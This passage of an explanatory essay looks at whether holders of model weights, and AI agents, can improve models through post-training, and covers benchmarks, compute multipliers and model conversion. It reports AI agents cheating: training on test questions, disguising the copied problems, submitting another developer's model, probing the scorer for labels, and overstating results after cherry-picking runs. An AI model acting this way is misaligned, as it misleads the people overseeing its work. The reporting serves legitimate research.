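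Models improved a lot in that time. GPT-4o answered directly, whereas GPT-5.2 could work for long periods with tools. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders judged GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a human expert's 71 per cent of the time. If Kourabi and Patel are right, an actor who stole GPT-4o's base model in 2024 already had weights that a developer could turn into a leading model of late 2025.

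The thief would still have lacked most of what OpenAI used to build it. OpenAI outspent other laboratories on training data, hired experts in many professions to write and grade tasks, and used the results to train the base further. Kourabi and Patel's account comes from an outside firm, and the weights could have changed between releases even if the models shared a base. Over the same period, Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pretraining runs. Heavy post-training let OpenAI keep up with them, but the case does not show that it could have done so indefinitely.

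### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

How far such a programme could go depends on whether post-training draws out existing abilities or teaches new ones. One way to test this is to give the base model many attempts at the same problem. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the RL-trained model succeeds every time, RL may only have made the model more reliable at something it could already do.

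In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of RL stays within the limits of the base model, whereas training on a stronger model's answers can go beyond them.

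RL can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose the base model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent. RL raises the first rate to 90 per cent but strengthens a habit that means the model can no longer solve the second problem. With one attempt at each, the average score rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent. With 500 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

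Later results are mixed, even within a single study. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model and a 12-billion-weight Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Like Yue and colleagues, they usually found that RL raised scores with one attempt and lowered them with 1,024. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised Qwen's score from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed RL's effect on scores for a set of programming contests. The outcome depended on the base model, the training problems and the test.

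Cheng and colleagues also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after RL, using 16 answers per question from each version. After RL, it used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7 per cent of its answers took an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, the base model compared every pair of positions directly in all 16 answers, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16. The base model might also have used binary search if sampled more than 16 times. Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can widen or narrow what a model solves in a given number of attempts just by changing how often it picks strategies it already has. A higher pass@k after RL is therefore weak evidence of a new ability, and a lower one does not show that RL can never create one.

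Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trace the narrowing to the fine-tuning that usually precedes RL. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights and applied RL to copies saved during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the score on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent, though some runs at this early stage failed to improve. Applying RL directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The narrowing appeared only when they fine-tuned the model on written solutions before applying RL, as developers usually do. This suggests that the fine-tuning, rather than RL, reduces the model's exploration.

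If the result holds for large models, a holder would do better to start RL from the original base than from a finished assistant. However, the comparison used only 32 attempts, far fewer than Cheng and colleagues' 1,024, and the base might have caught up if given more. Bansal and colleagues also found that on harder problems, adding mathematical text to the pretraining increased the gains from RL much more than quadrupling the model's size. Continued pretraining on relevant text might give an existing base some of the same benefit, but they did not test that.

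Cursor reports that Composer 2's average score and its best score in several attempts both rose throughout RL, and takes this as a sign that the training did more than reweight solutions the model already had. By Cheng and colleagues' argument, it could still be reweighting. But the distinction matters less for agents than it seems. Suppose a task takes 300 steps, any mistake makes the attempt fail, and the base model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. It will finish about one attempt in 5 million. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99.5 per cent, the agent will finish more than one attempt in five. RL has taught it no new step, but nobody could afford to run the base model enough times to get the same result. Epoch AI makes a similar point about METR's long tasks, many of which earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference compute.

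The firmer limit is that the model can't learn from problems where every attempt fails, because all the advantages are then zero. A trainer can break such problems into easier ones, use a verifier that gives partial credit, or show the model a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that the last option could add new ways of reasoning, but it isn't available to someone whose own model is the strongest they can access.

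## AI agents that carry out post-training

At Cursor and OpenAI, engineers chose the training data, built the environments and decided when to change course. For post-training to become part of a self-improvement loop, a model would have to do that work. Researchers have mostly tested this ability by giving an agent a small model to train, a few hours on one chip and a score to raise.

### Ten hours on one chip

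The standard test is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026). An agent gets a base model, a test to prepare it for, 10 hours on one H100 chip, and internet access. It gets no starter code or training data, so it has to write the training program and find or make the data before submitting a finished model. *PostTrainBench* uses four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights. Its seven tests cover school mathematics, competition mathematics (AIME), programming, science, health advice, creative writing and function calling (requesting a software tool in exactly the right format). Each agent faces all 28 combinations of model and test.

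In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma 3 to write short programs. Gemma solved none of the first 20 problems. Opus downloaded about 203,000 examples and started training, but the run hit a time limit after almost six hours, with only 38 per cent of its steps completed. With less than four hours left, Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, and tracked down a missing configuration file that stopped the new model from loading. Gemma then solved 29 per cent of the problems, and a last run on 30,000 examples raised that to 37 per cent. The agent's tokens cost $4.62, and 10 hours on an H100 cost up to $30.

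The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to tests where the makers' own post-training raised scores by fewer points. A point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on function calling.

### From 23 to 39 per cent

Claude Opus 4.6 led *PostTrainBench* at launch with 23.2 per cent, and the ICML version of the paper lists a best score of 27.9 per cent. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 per cent for its own system, which runs on the open model GLM-5.2.

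| Who did the post-training | Overall | Function calling | AIME | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Nobody, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 75.9% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0% | 9.7% | 11.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 94.4% | 7.5% | 26.4% |
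| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 92.0% | 11.4% | 34.7% |
| The models' makers | 51.1% | 85.0% | 29.2% | 70.2% |

The 7.5 per cent baseline makes the early results look better than they were. Base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, and they scored 8.5 per cent on the multiple-choice science test, where guessing would score 25. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raises the overall score to 18.1 per cent. Measured from 18.1 per cent, Opus 4.6 closed only 15 per cent of the gap to the makers' versions, while TrainExplorer closed 63 per cent. Agents have now passed 30 per cent, roughly the score Rank and colleagues expected them to reach fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. The researchers thought that going much further would take RL, training on a stronger model's answers, or new methods.

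Competition mathematics, writing and health advice account for almost four-fifths of the remaining weighted gap between TrainExplorer and the makers. Function calling, where success depends largely on format, is the only test on which the agents' models beat the makers' versions on average.

*TrainExplorer* attributes the weakness of ordinary agents to two habits. They stick with their first strategy, nearly always fine-tuning on written examples, and they change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. The system first searches a library of more than 300 research papers for methods that suit the task. One agent then proposes a single change to the data or the training, a second carries it out, and a third compares the result with the previous version. GLM-5.2 scored 7.3 points higher in this specialised scaffold than in the general-purpose Claude Code scaffold, where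 it scored 31.7. In tests with the smallest base model, removing the library lowered the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6.

The 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain. At launch, the leading agents' scores varied by around 2 points between runs. TrainExplorer also submits whichever version did best on the test during the search, and AIME has only 30 questions, so some of its choices may suit those particular questions. A fairer comparison would also run GPT-5.6 Sol in TrainExplorer's scaffold.

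Neither that paper's main table nor the one for RSI-Dojo, a related project, includes Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents may already do better. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest among agents in the RSI-Dojo comparison, at 36.4 per cent. It is an open model, so anyone with enough hardware can already run an agent about as good at this work as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Agents that trained on the test

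The rules forbid agents from training on test questions or submitting a model other than the one they received. Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect every run for violations, and gave offenders the base model's score. In one batch of agents, the inspecting model flagged 23 cases of training on test data. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the finished model that Qwen's developers had released.

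Some violations look more like confusion. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test questions because the public dataset labels them "train". In another run, it noted that it must not use OpenAI's models to generate training data, but after struggling for hours, it used them anyway. By then, the rule was probably no longer in its context window.

Opus 4.6 had the best score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, and Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, so capability alone doesn't explain the difference. Anyone who lets an agent train its own successor needs to keep the test questions out of the agent's reach, as AIDE² does with its hidden scores.

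### Teaching a model to train models

Agents can be trained to do post-training better. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns published research into practice tasks. The pipeline collects papers that introduce datasets, has an agent find the data and rebuild the scoring program, and discards tasks that don't run reliably or don't separate a strong model from a weak one. This left 281 tasks.

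Stronger models then spent up to five hours on each attempt at these tasks. Gao and colleagues kept a session only if it ended in a measurably better model and the agent had neither cheated nor shown certain bad habits, such as repeatedly changing methods without looking at what was going wrong. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on the remaining 324 sessions.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Combinations improved, before | Combinations improved, after |
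|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 7.7% | 16.5% | 1 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion weights | 13.1% | 29.9% | 11 of 28 | 26 of 28 |

The larger Qwen model matched GLM-5.2 and slightly outperformed GPT-5.5 in the same setup, though each of those models is many times its size. Much of the gain came from reliability. The model completed a valid training run in 15 of the 28 combinations before fine-tuning and in all 28 afterwards. It remained weak at competition mathematics because the stronger models rarely improved anything on the hard mathematics tasks, which left few good sessions to learn from.

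The method is cheap enough for a holder with modest hardware. In a sample of 100 sessions, 56 passed the filters, so collecting 324 would take about 580 attempts. If each attempt used one chip for the full five hours, the total would be 2,900 chip-hours, or under $9,000 at $3 an hour. Kimi K2.5 scored only 10.3 per cent on PostTrainBench, barely above a base model with no post-training, and might improve a lot with this kind of fine-tuning. But a holder whose model is the strongest available would have to use that model's sessions as examples. Gao and colleagues' filters would still pick out the successful sessions, though there would be fewer.

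### Why this is not yet self-improvement

Gao and colleagues note that they did not use their trained models to train better versions of themselves. The agents on PostTrainBench likewise all work on models far smaller than the ones they run on. K2.5 has 250 times as many weights as the largest of the four base models, and fully fine-tuning it takes at least 67 B200s for memory alone. Ten hours on that many chips is 670 chip-hours, so a failed first attempt like Opus 4.5's would waste a lot of compute. Training an adapter would need only a few chips, but that would still be several times the benchmark's budget.

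Small base models can also learn from stronger models. In the RSI-Dojo comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger model as a teacher in ten of its runs, mostly for writing and health advice, where a good answer is hard to define. The rules allow this, but an organization's strongest model has no stronger model to learn from.

The agents also have a target that is known to be attainable, because each base model's maker has already reached it or come close. They can download datasets that others assembled for the purpose and follow published recipes, which TrainExplorer does systematically. And they prepare a model for one test at a time. Rank and colleagues highlight a run in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma to 89 per cent on function calling, against 67 per cent for Google's version, which also had to hold conversations, write code and work in many languages. Nobody has shown that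 an agent can turn a base model into one that does all of this well, and an agent improving itself would need to keep all its abilities.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI internally used GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a rather loosely specified prompt. This goes further than post-training research models because Luna is a commercial model, though it is still weaker than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts every model in the family, including Sol, below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

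### Inventing a training method

An agent that has to improve the strongest model available will eventually run out of published recipes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether agents could invent new ones, using a real discovery, SDPO, as the standard of comparison. SDPO is a recent form of self-distillation in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 finished training too early to have seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each model 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access, and told it to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one.

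On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. At equal running time, and excluding the score it gained by repeating runs, it achieved 15 per cent, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents wrote up their work as if it had succeeded. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest result. In its private reasoning, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A loop that accepted such reports would build on improvements that didn't exist, so someone has to check every result, which takes up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

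Results from newer models made the test easier to interpret. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method without crediting its source, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So the agents not only lacked the idea but also had trouble making a known idea work, which is a more ordinary skill and has been improving quickly.

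Epoch AI's test covered only one method, SDPO, which is a small sample. It was also a demanding test, because Epoch AI chose SDPO knowing that it had worked, and most human researchers given the same 3,000 chip-hours wouldn't have found it either. The result shows that these agents can't yet be relied on to find a good new training method within a budget of several thousand dollars. It doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher, or what a thousand such attempts would produce.

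### Research questions without a score

Epoch AI's agents had a score to raise, but those in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) did not. Kirgis and colleagues gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents had six days and, according to *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026), $3,000 to spend. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' authors rejected both attempts. A second model in a different scaffold failed in the same ways.

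Two papers are a very small sample, and an author may judge an answer harshly because it differs from their own. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter that discusses the study, lists creativity and judgment among the things the agents lacked, and suggests that better training and scaffolds might supply them. Agents that can do the engineering are already useful to people who supply the judgment. This may be part of the reason Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate, which Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A holder of strong weights could work the same way with a few good researchers, but not without them.

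### Agents that beat human researchers

Agents have done much better on a problem with a clear score and cheap experiments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to work on training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one that makes mistakes. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Here the teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. The measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

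PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the student could reach 80 when trained on correct answers, a method that gets the student to 75 has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 hours in all, sharing their findings and code. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The team got much better results when it gave each agent a different broad direction, because otherwise the agents all converged on the same few ideas. Giving the agents detailed workflows or lists of ready-made ideas made the results worse.

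The comparison somewhat favored the agents, which could invent new methods while the researchers were tuning old ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, which revealed the correct label. Others trained with many random seeds and built on whichever did best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was no longer a real test, so the 0.97 is probably too high.

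Testing the methods on new data without redesigning them provides better evidence. The best method also worked for checking mathematical answers and computer programs. Another worked for mathematics but failed on programs because it depended on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for programs.

The methods have not been shown to work on larger models. Wen and colleagues tried one of the top performers, with a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The method added half a point, which was within the margin of error. It relies on the student model having clear preferences between replies before training, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. The researchers suspect that they measured the preferences badly, since they tried only one way of asking for them, so the method may still work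 at that scale.

Agents succeeded at this task but failed at Epoch AI's, although both had a score. One likely reason is that the existing methods left most of the gap open here, while Epoch AI's agents had to beat a strong baseline. Another is that each training run took less than two hours, so the nine agents could test many ideas and discard nearly all of them.

AIDE²'s scaffolds mostly still helped when moved to a stronger model, but the Sonnet 4 trial suggests that training methods found on small models may not. If small models are a good guide, only the few most promising methods need testing at full size; otherwise, the search itself has to run on the large model. K2.5 has eight times as many active weights as the 4-billion-weight student, so each token of training would take eight times as much arithmetic, and the agents could make far fewer failed attempts with the same compute.

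## Discoveries that need a new pretraining run

An agent that invents a better fine-tuning method can try it on K2.5 straight away. It can't do that with a better arrangement of the network's layers, because Moonshot trained K2.5's weights to work in the old arrangement. Discoveries about model size, the tokeniser, the pretraining data, the optimiser and the number format are also hard to apply to K2.5, though for different reasons.

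### What a finished model inherits from its training

Discoveries about model size are the clearest example. K2 represents each token inside the network as a list of 7,168 numbers and passes the list through 61 layers. Nearly all its weights are in matrices with 7,168 rows or columns. A researcher who finds that a wider network learns faster can't apply this to K2 without adding blank rows or columns to those matrices and then training the model to use them.

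The architecture is the set of calculations that the network performs with its weights. Training fits each layer's weights to the layers around it, so the fortieth layer learns to use the output of the thirty-ninth. In an attention layer, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, the weights produce a query from the current token and compare it with a key from each earlier one. If a new design replaces that comparison with a running summary of the text, the network no longer performs the calculation that the old query and key weights were trained for.

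A tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, about 160,000 pieces in K2's case. The model's input and output tables have a row of weights for each piece. Under a new tokeniser, row 5,000 might stand for a different string, and a number that used to be one piece might be split into four digits. The change mostly disrupts these tables, but the middle layers were also trained on text split the old way.

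Pretraining data affects every weight, so nobody can remove the effect of a bad web page afterwards. Whoever holds the weights can add better text by continued pretraining, as Cursor did, but 155 billion excellent tokens would be only 1 per cent of K2's existing pretraining data. Developers also usually end pretraining with very small adjustments, which let the weights settle. Teaching the model a lot more requires large adjustments again, which disturb what it has already learned.

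The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, mentions one called Muon that has begun to replace the usual AdamW. Nothing in a finished model stops its holder from switching optimisers for later training. But a better optimiser saves compute only on the tokens it processes, and K2 has already been trained on 15.5 trillion. The benefit to later training may also be limited, since Muon gave little advantage in fine-tuning models pretrained with AdamW when Moonshot's researchers tested it in 2025.

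Numerical precision works similarly. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones gets roughly twice as much arithmetic from the same chips, but this benefit ends with the run. Someone who has the finished weights can still round them, as Baseten did with K2.5, or simulate the rounding during fine-tuning so that the model adapts to it. This is the easiest of the six kinds of discovery to use after pretraining.

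### Compute multipliers

Developers measure the value of such discoveries in compute multipliers. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained them in the roadshow video for the company's share sale in November 2026, which Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute to train, a 4x multiplier lets the company train an equally good one with 25, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have taken 400.

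A 4x multiplier would cut the compute needed to match K2's pretraining run from 3 × 10^24 operations to 7.5 × 10^23. It would not improve K2 itself, because that run is already finished.

Brown told investors that Anthropic multiplies its physical computing capacity by all the multipliers it has found, and calls the product its total effective compute. He also expects the gains to compound, with Claude finding new multipliers by itself at an increasing rate. The video was part of a sales pitch, and Brown didn't name any multipliers or give their sizes.

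Published experiments suggest that multipliers stack, but their combined gain is less than their product. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without a series of well-known improvements, including newer optimisers and activation functions. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold compute saving over an older kind of network, but the actual saving from using everything together was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate research papers leads to the same error, which a laboratory avoids if it measures each new multiplier on top of all the previous ones, as a careful one presumably would.

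### Better data, or better algorithms?

It is hard to say how quickly multipliers accumulate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collects estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own guess, which includes post-training, is about 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Several well-known estimates are around 3 or 4, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is a coincidence, because some of them measure savings in training and another measures savings in running a model.

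Ho is a little suspicious of his own estimate that efficiency improves 10-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with a different kind of attention, but the two designs aren't different enough to explain a million-fold gain.

One explanation is that most of the improvement came from the data. Ho credits the best version of this argument to Beren Millidge, who says developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Training on a larger model's output can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Someone with a strong model can use this method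 to make smaller copies of it with little compute, but not to make a model stronger than the teacher.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested the data explanation directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text ranged from 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better recipes.

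Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But independent effects on scores don't imply that the two multipliers can be multiplied together. Switching from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions of both saved about 15-fold in all, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44.

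The experiment's results also may not apply to frontier models. K2's pretraining used 300,000 times as much compute as the experiment. A small model has too little capacity to waste any on junk, while a huge one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, clean collection. Patel and Han think the model recipes were valuable mainly because they made it possible to train at large scale without the run breaking down, which a test at 10^19 operations can't measure.

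If data does account for most of the progress, a developer with old weights can still benefit by using better text in continued pretraining and better tasks in RL. Agents can do a lot of the work of improving the data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in data by training on different versions and seeing which model does better. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is also sceptical that a shortage of data would stop AI progress from accelerating, though it expects some slowing.

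But most of the collections Patel and Han compared are different selections from the same scrape of the web. Choosing well among those pages helps most when the model hasn't been trained on them yet. K2 has probably already been trained on much of what a better filter would select, along with a great deal that it would reject.

### Innovations that need scale

Ho's second explanation is that a few innovations save more compute the larger the training run. Most of the evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level, which takes more compute.

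The reason is easiest to see in a formula. Suppose a model's error, above the minimum that no model can get below, falls with training compute C as a × C^(−α) under the old method and b × C^(−β) under the new one. The new method then matches an old run of size C with f(C) times less compute, where

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the multiplier grows without limit as compute increases. For example, if α is 60 per cent of β, f grows as C^0.4, so every thousandfold increase in compute makes the multiplier 16 times larger.

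The table shows three hypothetical innovations. The first saves the same amount at every scale, while the second and third follow the C^0.4 rule from different starting points. The last two columns show how long that many operations would take on B200 chips running at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak.

| Training compute (operations) | Fixed multiplier | Growing multiplier | Growing multiplier with a bad start | Time on 8 B200s | Time on 1,000 B200s |
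|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 26 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 10^22 | 2 | 32 | 8 | 18 days | 3.5 hours |
| 10^25 | 2 | 500 | 126 | 50 years | 5 months |

Someone with one server, testing ideas at 10^19 operations, couldn't tell the first innovation from the second and would discard the third. With 1,000 chips, the same person could find out how well all three work at 10^22 in an afternoon or two, but would need five months for a single run at 10^25, where the big savings are. Gundlach and colleagues argue that small developers get less out of real innovations that depend on scale, and have trouble recognising them.

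Small tests can also overrate an idea. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An agent that runs thousands of tiny experiments could therefore end up with a long list of multipliers that a large run wouldn't confirm. Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish a good deal about what worked in their large runs, which can help the holder, but Anthropic has strong reasons to keep its multipliers secret.

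Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much of past progress depended on scale. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, about the size of a notable run in 2023, they reconstruct a total saving of 3,360-fold since the LSTM:

- Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer accounts for 352-fold.
- A better balance between model size and data accounts for 3.7-fold. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. DeepMind found in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that the amount of text should grow just as fast. The two rules nearly agree for small runs, so following the wrong one became expensive only as budgets grew.
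- Everything else they included accounts for 2.6-fold.

Because these factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives the first two 88 per cent. At 10^16 operations, all the innovations together might have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than chips improved over the same ten years.

The extrapolation is risky. The largest networks in the comparison had 29 million weights, and Ho points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 operations, five orders of magnitude short of where the conclusion applies. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that far less work has gone into tuning LSTMs for large runs, so a better-tuned one might close some of the gap. Their method doesn't capture the effect of data very well, and that is where Patel and Han found the larger gain. Two innovations are also a small sample for predicting what the next one will be like.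 Still, the finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale seems solid within the range they tested, and nothing in it suggests that the growth stops there.

Ho also concludes that if much of the measured progress came from enlarging runs that used a couple of old ideas, more research effort without more training compute would yield less than past trends imply. He leans towards thinking this would hold back a loop of AI improving AI, though he considers the evidence shaky and notes that the argument applies less to improvements in data.

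### Converting a trained model

A developer can sometimes adopt a new architecture without starting from random weights, by replacing one part of a trained network and training further until the rest has adjusted.

DeepSeek did this on a large scale in September 2025. Its V3.1-Terminus model, with 671 billion weights, used ordinary attention, which compares each new token with every earlier one. By the hundred-thousandth token of a long session, that means 100,000 comparisons in every layer. DeepSeek wanted each token to look closely at only 2,048 earlier ones. According to its technical report on the converted model, V3.2-Exp, the work went like this:

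1. DeepSeek added a small, cheap component called an indexer, which scores the earlier tokens by how relevant they are likely to be.
2. It froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to predict where the old attention had been looking. This took 2.1 billion tokens.
3. It switched to the new attention, in which each token sees only the 2,048 that the indexer ranks highest, and trained all the weights on another 944 billion tokens.
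4. It repeated the post-training it had used for V3.1-Terminus, so that the two models would be comparable.

| Test | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 68.4 | 67.8 |

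The conversion hardly changed the model's quality, and DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half. It used about 6 per cent as many tokens as the 14.8 trillion in V3's original pretraining. Training K2.5 on the same number of tokens would take about 64,000 chip-hours, or under three days on 1,000 B200s, and somewhat longer in practice because long documents need extra arithmetic. Repeating the post-training could easily take more compute than the conversion. Someone who has the finished model but not its RL recipe would have to convert the finished model and hope that its trained behaviour survived.

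The conversion took little compute because the new attention only had to imitate the old one, which also limited what it could achieve. DeepSeek got a model that was about as good as the original and needed much less compute to run on long texts. Whoever holds the model could use that saving to run more agents, but the agents would not be smarter.

Turning a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture of experts can raise quality a little. The developer copies the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time, perhaps eight times, and adds a router that sends each token to a few of the copies. The copies start out identical, so the model loses little at first, and further training lets them specialise. In 2024 Nvidia researchers converted Nemotron-4 15B, a dense model with 15 billion weights. After training on a trillion more tokens, the converted model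 scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, an older test of broad knowledge. The original model scored 65.3 per cent after further training on the same tokens. The 2.3-point gain is modest for that much training, and K2.5 is already a mixture of experts.

Enlarging a trained model comes closest to replacing a pretraining run, but it saves the least computation. One method stacks copies of a small model's layers to make a deeper network, then trains the result. In *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), Du and colleagues report that a 7-billion-weight model built this way needed 194 billion tokens to reach the same loss as a conventional one after 300 billion, a saving of 35 per cent. The same saving on the run of roughly 10^26 operations that Cursor planned for its larger model would still leave 6.5 × 10^25 operations, which would take 1,000 B200s more than two and a half years. The small model in the experiment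 had only a short training run, so starting from a model as thoroughly trained as K2.5 might save more or less.

The tokeniser is easier to replace. Minixhofer and colleagues showed in 2024 that a second network could predict suitable rows of weights for a new vocabulary, and that further training on less than a billion tokens closed most of the remaining performance gap. But better tokenisers don't help much either. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about 1.7-fold, and consider that figure highly uncertain.

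### What better pretraining adds

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks nearly all of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes the many other techniques as mostly harnessing what a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text. He proposes tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

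OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its base models, measured on private text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger runs and better methods both lower the loss, so the acceleration doesn't measure compute multipliers. But the cause makes little difference to someone who holds a base model from 2025, because either way the model was falling behind OpenAI's newer ones that much faster in 2026.

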